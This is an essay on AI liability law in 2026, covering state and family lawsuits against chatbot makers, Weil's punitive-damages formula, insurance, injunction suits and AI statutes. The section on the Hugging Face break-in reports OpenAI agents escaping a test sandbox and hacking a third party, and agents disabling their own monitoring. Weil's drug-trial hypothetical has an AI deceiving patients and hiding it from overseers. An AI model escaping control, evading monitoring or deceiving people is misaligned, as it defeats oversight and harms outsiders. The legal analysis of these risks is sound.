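State attorneys general were slower to sue than families, but many have now done so. Texas began investigating Character.AI in December 2024, and Kentucky sued the company early in 2026. By May 2026, Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The state brought a civil suit in June. On 14 October, seven weeks after most states settled with Meta, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona,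 Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the eight complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe. Among other things, they say the products helped with violence and suicide, encouraged delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They point out that OpenAI gave 12 and 13 as suitable ages for its app, and say it broke a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

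| Who is suing | Main legal theory | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Injured users and families | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | A defect or carelessness caused this person's injury |
| The eight states | Deceptive business practices | OpenAI's claims about safety were misleading |
| Montana, among others | Privacy law | OpenAI took children's data without proper consent |
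| California | Public nuisance, unfair competition | OpenAI's practices endanger or mislead the public |

As in the Meta cases, a state that sues over deception does not have to prove what caused any one child's injury or death. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. With Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. OpenAI could win some of those cases and still face large penalties in the others. The tobacco companies were in a similar position in 1997.

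The attorneys general of California and Delaware already had a different kind of power over OpenAI, because the company began as a charity and needed them not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional business. In September 2025 both wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots, and in October they let the plan go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions on how it oversees safety. They got those conditions within weeks and without a trial. But the conditions concern the company's management, and few AI developers will need this kind of permission.

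### What made the companies change

Both companies changed their products for teenagers while these suits were pending, and no court ordered them to.

| Date | Change | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and new limits for minors | Garcia's suit and a New York Times article |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families |
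| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raine suit and letters from attorneys general |
| September 2025 | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages | A Senate hearing later the same day |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | The FTC inquiry, California's new law and a Senate bill |

Lawsuits deserve the most credit for the earliest changes. Character.AI announced its first safeguards on the day Garcia sued, when no American agency was publicly pressing it about self-harm. The newspaper article would have embarrassed the company even without the suit, but much of the article's news came from the suit.

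OpenAI's case is less clear. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later it promised parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. A company can't easily design and test such controls in five weeks, so OpenAI had probably started before the suit, and the suit probably made it finish sooner. OpenAI was also under pressure from 44 attorneys general, who had warned the day before the suit that they would hold AI companies accountable for harm to children.

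The ban on open-ended chats for minors was the largest change and the hardest to attribute to a lawsuit. Garcia's case had been under way for a year without producing the ban. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the FTC demanded information, California passed its law, and two senators introduced a bill to ban minors from using AI companions. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. A coming law also gives a company a reason to act that a single suit does not, because the law would apply to every child who uses the service.

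However, the families had helped create that pressure. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, and Garcia campaigned for the California law. Without their suits, officials would have known much less about what the chatbots had told the two boys. The lawsuits therefore contributed to the laws and the hearing, though it's difficult to say how much.

Meta's case suggests that press coverage and pressure from politicians can be enough to make a company change its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation the next day. Within about two weeks Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Meta did not need a new lawsuit over the chatbots to make this change,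 although it already faced thousands of suits over Instagram and Facebook.

These changes also have limits. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and child connect their accounts. Neither those controls nor age checks would have helped the three adults who died in the early ChatGPT cases. A company can also reverse a voluntary change unless a statute, settlement or court order requires the company to keep it.

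### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The independent evaluator METR reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. More than a dozen attorneys general then asked the company to preserve documents, and California began an investigation. Eight states sued in October, citing OpenAI's admissions about the incident. Iowa added a separate claim, filed less than three months after the disclosure, over how the company tests autonomous agents.

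California sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appeared to be the first state suit over the incident. That is right if it means a suit mainly about the break-in. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also asking for civil penalties.

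*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He described it as one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control. It isn't clear what the other 79 were or how serious they were, so the number is weak evidence until the state explains it.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI developer has identified. This is a weak defence, though it may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue. If every developer knew that agents might misbehave in this way, OpenAI could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. It can argue more persuasively that it took reasonable precautions against a problem nobody has solved. OpenAI also says that since July it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. These steps came before California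 sued, so the suit did not prompt them, though the state's investigation may have influenced them.

Using OpenAI's own reports against it could discourage other companies from publishing. Bonta's complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability will make developers look less closely for danger applies here, since the state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published nothing. But a state can hardly ignore an admission like the October disclosure. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which limits how much they can withhold.

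Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for the case. Courts disagreed about it in the opioid litigation, and AI agents are even less like traditional public nuisances, such as blocked roads, than pills are. California's courts have been more willing than most to extend the doctrine. Cities and counties there used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and won a $305 million settlement in 2019, 19 years after they first sued.

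The federal government had brought no widely known case over the break-in by early December. Federal prosecutors can charge people with computer crimes, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises about security. Neither can suspend a company's permit the way California's DMV suspended Cruise's.

### Why so few victims of rogue agents have sued

Few if any private plaintiffs have sued over the break-in. The obvious candidate is Hugging Face, which had to investigate the attack and repair its systems. A federal law on computer fraud lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it covers intentional access. OpenAI's agents apparently acted without anyone telling them to, and it is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's aims as its developer's intent. Hugging Face also depends on AI developers to use its platform, so it has a business reason to settle any dispute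 quietly.

Hugging Face users would have a harder time suing. Under *TransUnion*, a federal court would require a concrete injury, and an agent getting into a server that stored a user's files might not be enough. A negligence claim would also be hard to win without a physical injury.

Members of the public have the weakest claims, although California says they are the ones in danger. A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if it has harmed her in a different way from everyone else. She can sue under California's unfair competition law only if she has lost money or property, and even then she can't collect civil penalties. An attorney general doesn't have to meet either requirement, which explains why states have led on agents, although families led on chatbots.

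Campaign groups have tried another route with a suit in November 2026 that asks for an injunction.

### Who moved first, and who has bound anyone

| Months from first public evidence | Chatbots and self-harm (March 2023) | OpenAI's break-in (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First American suit by a victim or family | 19 | None widely known |
| First state investigation | 21 | Under 4 |
| First state suit | 34 | 3 |
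| First rule written for the problem takes effect | 32 | None widely known |
| First known settlement with victims | 34 | None widely known |

In the United States, a private plaintiff acted first on chatbots, but only two months before Texas began its investigation. Legislatures were the first to impose binding requirements on the companies about self-harm. Garcia's settlement then bound Character.AI and Google to terms that remain secret, and Kahn's restraining order bound OpenAI over a single account. The state suits had produced no comparable order by early December, though the states are seeking much broader ones.

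The states acted first on agents, but they have not yet obliged OpenAI to do anything. The two columns also show that attorneys general now act much faster. Kentucky sued a chatbot company almost three years after the first reports of harm, while Iowa sued over agents after three months. The states sued faster partly because OpenAI disclosed promptly, and partly because they had learned how to sue over software from cases against social media companies.

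Several kinds of harm remain outside the reach of both private lawsuits and regulators. Victims of AI-assisted crime may not know which model to blame. If someone runs a freely downloadable model at home, its developer has no chat logs, so a grieving family might have neither the record that the Raines had nor a company worth suing. The eight states complain that ChatGPT weakens critical thinking, but no individual could easily prove such a loss, and the states' cases depend on what OpenAI promised. When agents disable their monitoring inside a company and are caught before they hurt anyone, there is no victim.

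## Harms too large or too late for damages

OpenAI can probably afford to compensate every family now suing it over ChatGPT, but no AI developer could cover the damage from a pandemic that its model helped someone start. Damages would also come too late for the people who died, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no working court left to award damages at all. For harms like these, the threat of a lawsuit is useful only if it makes developers more careful beforehand.

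### When a company cannot pay

Once the harm a company might cause exceeds its assets, the threat of damages no longer grows with the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, with damage of $1 trillion for the safer release and $5 trillion for the riskier one. The riskier release earns more if nothing goes wrong. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the developer, because a jury could decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

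In a hypothetical case, a developer is worth $800 billion and would earn an extra $2 billion from the riskier of two releases. After a disaster, it would have a 50% chance of losing a negligence case if it had chosen the safer release and a 90% chance if it had chosen the riskier one.

| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to other people | $10 billion | $50 billion |
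| Expected payment under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected payment under negligence | $4 billion | $7.2 billion |

Under negligence, the developer chooses the safer release because the riskier one would add $2 billion to its profit but $3.2 billion to its expected payment. If the riskier release added $4 billion to profit instead, the developer would choose it, even though the safer release prevents $40 billion of expected harm.

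Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how much negligence law can achieve. A developer with $5 billion of assets might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose from three safety programmes. The totals in the last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected total under strict liability | Expected total including all harm |
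|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads the company to choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be best for everyone together. If courts instead treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company will adopt it, since it would cost $50 million and the basic programme would cost $60 million on average. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, the company will do better to keep the basic one, which would still cost $60 million on average, than to comply at a cost of $200 million. A regulator that could refuse permission to release the model would not have this problem.

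Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to give lawyers more influence inside AI companies. A company's chief lawyer can tell managers that better testing might save the business after a disaster. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't make that argument, and more of the decisions may fall to executives and programmers who worry less about the danger.

A developer may be able to pay even less than its market value suggests. Much of that value depends on expected future profits, and investors would sharply lower their expectations after a catastrophe.

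The incentives get worse once a ruinous claim is pending. A developer with $10 billion might expect to lose a $30 billion lawsuit in two years. If it does nothing, its owners will get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $30 billion and an 80% chance of losing the $10 billion. That bet loses $2 billion on average, but it gives the owners a 20% chance of keeping $10 billion after they pay the claim. The victims would bear most of the loss, and the owners would have little reason to care whether the new model was dangerous. A judge has to approve unusual uses of a bankrupt company's money, but the developer might release the model before it files for bankruptcy.

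### Weil's proposal

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes to remedy this by combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and an unusual use of punitive damages.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for the harm those models cause, as people already are if they blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, and the required amount would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer would write it an affordable policy or investors would put up enough money to cover the risk. The insurer would charge for the danger from the day of release, even if the developer's managers did not believe in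 it. Weil admits that this is partly regulation, because an agency would have to measure each model's capabilities and set the required amount of insurance.

Insurance alone would not solve Ramakrishnan's problem. An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it would charge the same for a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm as for a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Weil relies on punitive damages to make the developer care about the difference. If a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the developer would pay for having risked the disaster as well as for the harm.

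Weil imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which is divided among the patients as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. Weil also suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of such awards could go into a fund for AI safety.

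Not every injury is equally good evidence of a larger danger, so Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the money. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA),

where

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate,
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages,
- CT is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause,
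- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of disaster. It is 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%.

Now suppose the system deceived only 50 of the patients, and harmed the other 50 by confusing two units of measurement. Teaching it not to deceive people would do much more to prevent a disaster than correcting the unit error.

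| | Deceived patients | Patients given the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 |
| Compensatory damages each (CP) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Link to the risk of disaster (EP) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages each (S) | $33.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Punitive damages in total | $1.67 billion | $0.33 billion |

The average link, EA, is 0.6. The developer still pays $2 billion, but five-sixths of it goes to the patients whose injuries are more closely linked to the danger.

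### Whether small incidents come first

Weil's scheme fails if the first serious incident is the catastrophe itself. Nobody can then collect punitive damages for an earlier warning.

Even the drug trial example depends on how likely the warning was. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going visibly wrong, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this because CT is the harm expected in advance, so CT would be $1 million rather than $10 million, and each patient would receive $200 million. But the total would be $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer and bring back the original problem. Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $2 billion and charge too little for the risk.

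The scheme can deter larger disasters when warnings are more common. Weil calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if 1,000 warning incidents happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a developer could insure. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he put the largest available policies at about $10 billion. On that figure, the scheme could deter a $10 trillion disaster with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, but only a $100 billion disaster with ten.

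The events of 2026 suggest that hacking by AI agents produces many small incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed against five AI companies in November, lists the Hugging Face break-in, an attempt to break into a university's digital library, and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. But few if any victims have sued over these incidents, and under Weil's scheme a developer pays for them only if somebody sues. If a model helped terrorists make a pathogen, there might be much less warning, because their first success could kill thousands of people.

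Developers might also prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of disaster. A company could train its model never to deceive patients in drug trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more was at stake. Weil's formula reduces the incentive to do this. If the company halves the small harms and leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, CT falls by half, each remaining plaintiff's share doubles, and total punitive damages stay at $2 billion. But if it eliminates the small harms, nobody can sue and it pays nothing. Weil acknowledges this problem, and wants juries to give heavy weight to how closely each injury is linked with the risk of disaster.

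Some harms are too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then releasing a dangerous system in its hurry to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta responsible for what OpenAI's system did, and Weil thinks such cases may call for direct regulation.

### Asking a jury for the odds

If a jury bases damages on the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster, it would award $2 billion if it put the risk at 0.2%, but only $200 million if it put the risk at 0.02%. AI experts' estimates of such risks differ by far more than a factor of ten.

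Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate, and make it earlier. By the time of a trial, the jury knows how the system failed, but it would still have to estimate what a reasonable developer should have believed at release, to avoid judging the company by hindsight. Specialists could help by testing, for each route to disaster, whether the model could follow it and how likely it would be to try. Adding up the results would give a minimum estimate of the risk, since the specialists might miss some routes.

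He also told AXRP that juries do not have to be accurate, as long as they are not biased. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award, and mistakes in both directions would cancel out. That is less true for awards near the limit of what a company can pay. If the correct award is $10 billion, half of juries might award $19 billion and the other half $1 billion. The average award is still $10 billion, but a company with $10 billion can pay only that much of the larger award, so it expects to pay $5.5 billion on average.

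### Legal limits on punitive damages

Under current law, a plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, so a developer that had been careful, or merely negligent, would owe none. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop this requirement, but that legislatures are more likely to do it. Judges could not easily drop it for AI alone, and they cannot announce a new rule before a suitable case reaches them. A legislature could tell developers, before any harm occurred, what they would owe.

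But no legislature can override the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The punitive damages in Weil's drug trial are 200 times the compensatory damages, but he points out that some precedents allow high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage if it had worked.

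*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a harder obstacle. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's awards would come close to doing that, because nearly all the risk they charge for falls on people who were never in the drug trial. A legislature might avoid this problem by making developers pay the state for creating the risk, but that would be public enforcement.

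### Is it negligent to release the model at all?

Weil wants strict liability partly because he expects courts in negligence cases not to consider the decision to release a model. If he ran somebody over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because the plaintiff could not name a reasonable precaution the developer had missed.

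Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law, because releasing a model that nobody can control may itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts tolerate unnecessary car trips because nearly everyone drives, but people do not accept the release of dangerous AI in the same way. A developer that told a jury it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour would risk punitive damages for releasing it anyway. He found no AI company that had tried this defence. Those whose pleadings he read said they had taken reasonable precautions.

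*Lance* is good evidence that a court can treat a release as negligent, but weaker evidence that plaintiffs would often win, because an AI model may be very useful to millions of people and very dangerous in the hands of a few. Ramakrishnan himself suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early, so that fear of lawsuits does not keep useful models off the market. If judges did this, few juries would consider whether the developer should have released the model.

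He and Weil also disagree about how the law should treat those benefits. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals break into computers, but it may help defenders even more. Strict liability would make its developer pay for the break-ins without compensating it for the attacks the model prevented. Weil would rather pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes, than give developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on other people.

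Strict liability would also need a limit on which models it covers. Ramakrishnan asks whether it should apply only to a model that can attack a power grid by itself, or also to one that can find flaws in complicated code, or even in simple code. To set that limit, a court would have to weigh how dangerous each ability is, as it would in a negligence case. The existing strict liability doctrine, which applies to dynamite and tigers, covers only uncommon activities. If many companies soon release models with these abilities, developers can argue that the doctrine no longer applies.

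### Who would insure a catastrophe

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, and some have been trying to avoid AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms, made exclusions for generative AI available to insurers. An insurer can absorb one very large loss, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

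Anthropic gave investors a similar warning on 10 November 2026, in documents for a planned sale of shares. As quoted in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, it referred to "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", and said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies selling shares describe remote dangers partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the statement does not show that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely. But the possible shortfall in insurance is a serious problem for Weil's scheme. A law requiring enough insurance to cover a catastrophe would amount to a ban, because no developer could buy that much, while a law requiring only what insurers now sell would leave most of the risk uncovered. A $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that federal agencies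 commonly use.

Weil would start from the amount of insurance the market offers and let companies prove that they can buy more. If a developer obtained a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would address harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would address the risk of larger ones.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance but limits what they owe after an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues have suggested it as a possible template for AI. Weil objects that a limit makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing the worst accidents. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI. This is also a reason not to expect too much from insurers, who would have to judge whether a model was safe enough to cover.

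Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that insurance against hacking is a poor precedent for relying on insurers to make AI safe. Many people expected insurers to improve security by charging careless companies more, but insurers had little reliable data on which precautions worked, the methods of attack kept changing, and competition for customers discouraged them from asking difficult questions. Many policies also paid for lawyers who, after a break-in, discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the report. This resembles the problem of discouraged testing.

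Insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, and many began to require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. They could learn from those losses because there were thousands of them, but they can't learn from AI catastrophes in the same way.

### Suing before anyone is hurt

An injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem because it does not depend on what the company can pay. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. They want an injunction to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

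The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves,
- developing AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence,
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe,
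- deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. The complaint cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Statements like this make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, and the groups need evidence about what these five companies' next models would do.

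The groups also have to show that they are entitled to sue, which under this law requires lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. That may be enough in California, where the state's highest court in 2023 allowed a doctors' association to rely on staff time spent responding to a policy of the insurer Aetna. Federal courts have since become stricter about such claims, which may be one reason the groups chose a state court.

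Proving that the companies are breaking the law may be harder. No statute forbids building AI that equals human intelligence, so that part of the case probably depends on public nuisance law. The hacking claims have a firmer basis, because breaking into computers is a crime, but the companies can reply that nobody told the agents to do it.

A judge would also have to decide whether a court should issue such an order at all. California's test for a preliminary injunction is more flexible than the federal one, but the judge would still weigh an uncertain danger against the immediate harm of stopping five large companies. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to regulate a complicated industry. Here, someone would have to define "new model", decide whether a security update counts as one, and check that the companies complied. The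 order would also leave every other developer free to continue. The lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could win such a case before a disaster.

Bot Mutiny reported that no company had answered the complaint by 13 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) mentioned no ruling five days later, and no judge appears to have ruled by early December.

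Florida's attorney general had already asked for a narrower order. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the state wanted a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The request was still pending in mid-November, but Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida filed it and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. If the request caused the pause, it did more to slow risky development than any AI verdict or settlement so far. But OpenAI was also under pressure from other states over the Hugging Face break-in, and no court has ordered it to continue the pause.

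A separate suit accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Even if all four thought a joint pause was the safest course, they would have to consider whether a court might punish them for it.

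## Who is allowed to sue under AI laws

Anyone injured by an AI company's carelessness can already sue it for negligence. AI laws usually add duties that negligence law doesn't clearly impose, such as publishing a safety plan. The legislature also decides who can sue a company for ignoring those duties and how much the company might have to pay.

| Law | Main duty | Who can enforce it | Maximum payment | In force |
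|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan for the most powerful models, and report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Have a plan for chatbot users who mention suicide, and protect minors | People injured by a violation | No maximum; at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
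| New York companion chatbot law | Have a plan for users who mention suicide | State attorney general | $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| Colorado AI law, as rewritten in 2026 | Tell people when AI helps decide on jobs, loans or housing | State attorney general | $20,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Safety and transparency duties that increase with the risk | European Commission and national authorities | 7% of worldwide revenue, or €35 million if that is higher | In stages since February 2025 |
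| EU Product Liability Directive | Pay for injuries that defective products cause, including software | Injured people | No maximum | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |

SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and RAISE (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) each leave enforcement to one official and set low penalties. The only private claim in SB 53 is for employees, who can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists penalties of $10 million and $30 million in an earlier version of the New York bill, RAISE, ten times what the state finally enacted. A single violation of SB 53 would cost Meta at most $1 million, while the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta.

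California and New York have similar chatbot rules, but families can sue under California's SB 243, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. SB 243's $1,000 minimum for damages matters little to parents whose child has died, because their actual losses are far larger. The law helps them more by requiring companies to have a plan for suicidal users, so they don't have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have had one. But they must show that the violation injured them, which Illinois's biometric privacy law does not require.

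Colorado's first AI law never took effect. The state passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems, then postponed it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department sued to block it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Negligence suits are less exposed to this pressure, because it is harder for companies to persuade a legislature to abandon a duty of care than a new statute.

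### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it on its own servers. The 1985 directive it replaces left this unclear. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

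Suppose the AI boiler controller that injured the woman upstairs had been on sale in Germany. She would first give the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The judge could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test logs, with protection for trade secrets. This is narrower than American discovery, but many European claimants have had nothing like it. The judge must presume that the controller was defective if

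- the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence,
- the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or
- it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Even with the logs, she might find it excessively difficult to prove how the software failed. In that case, if she can show that a defect was likely, the judge must presume it. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

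These presumptions resemble the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to apply to AI, though he would keep a negligence standard. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation when defective commercial AI software causes harm.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't compensate people for exposure to a risk, so someone who fears that a model will help make a pathogen has no claim until the pathogen has hurt them. Companies can't claim either, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. AI developers are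 likely to use this defence often, because they understand little about how their models work.

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people with other kinds of loss, such as a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected. It would have applied to claims based on fault. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

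In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect lawmakers to agree. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, said that dropping it would benefit only big technology companies. People with these losses now depend on each country's negligence law.

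### What Congress has and has not done

As of early December 2026, Congress had neither given people injured by AI a new right to sue its developers nor blocked their suits. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on a wide range of state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a second failed attempt to block state laws later that year. The main proposals since then were still pending.

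| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Create a federal product liability claim over AI | Introduced September 2025 |
| RISE Act | Shield developers from suits over professionals' use of AI if they publish technical details | Introduced June 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
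| FRONTIER Act | Regulate the most powerful models and block some state laws | In committee since July 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Proposed October 2026 |

Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control the House.

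The DEFIANCE Act has got furthest in Congress, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* describes a claim against individuals who knowingly make or spread sexually explicit deepfakes. That claim would do little to a company whose model produced the images.

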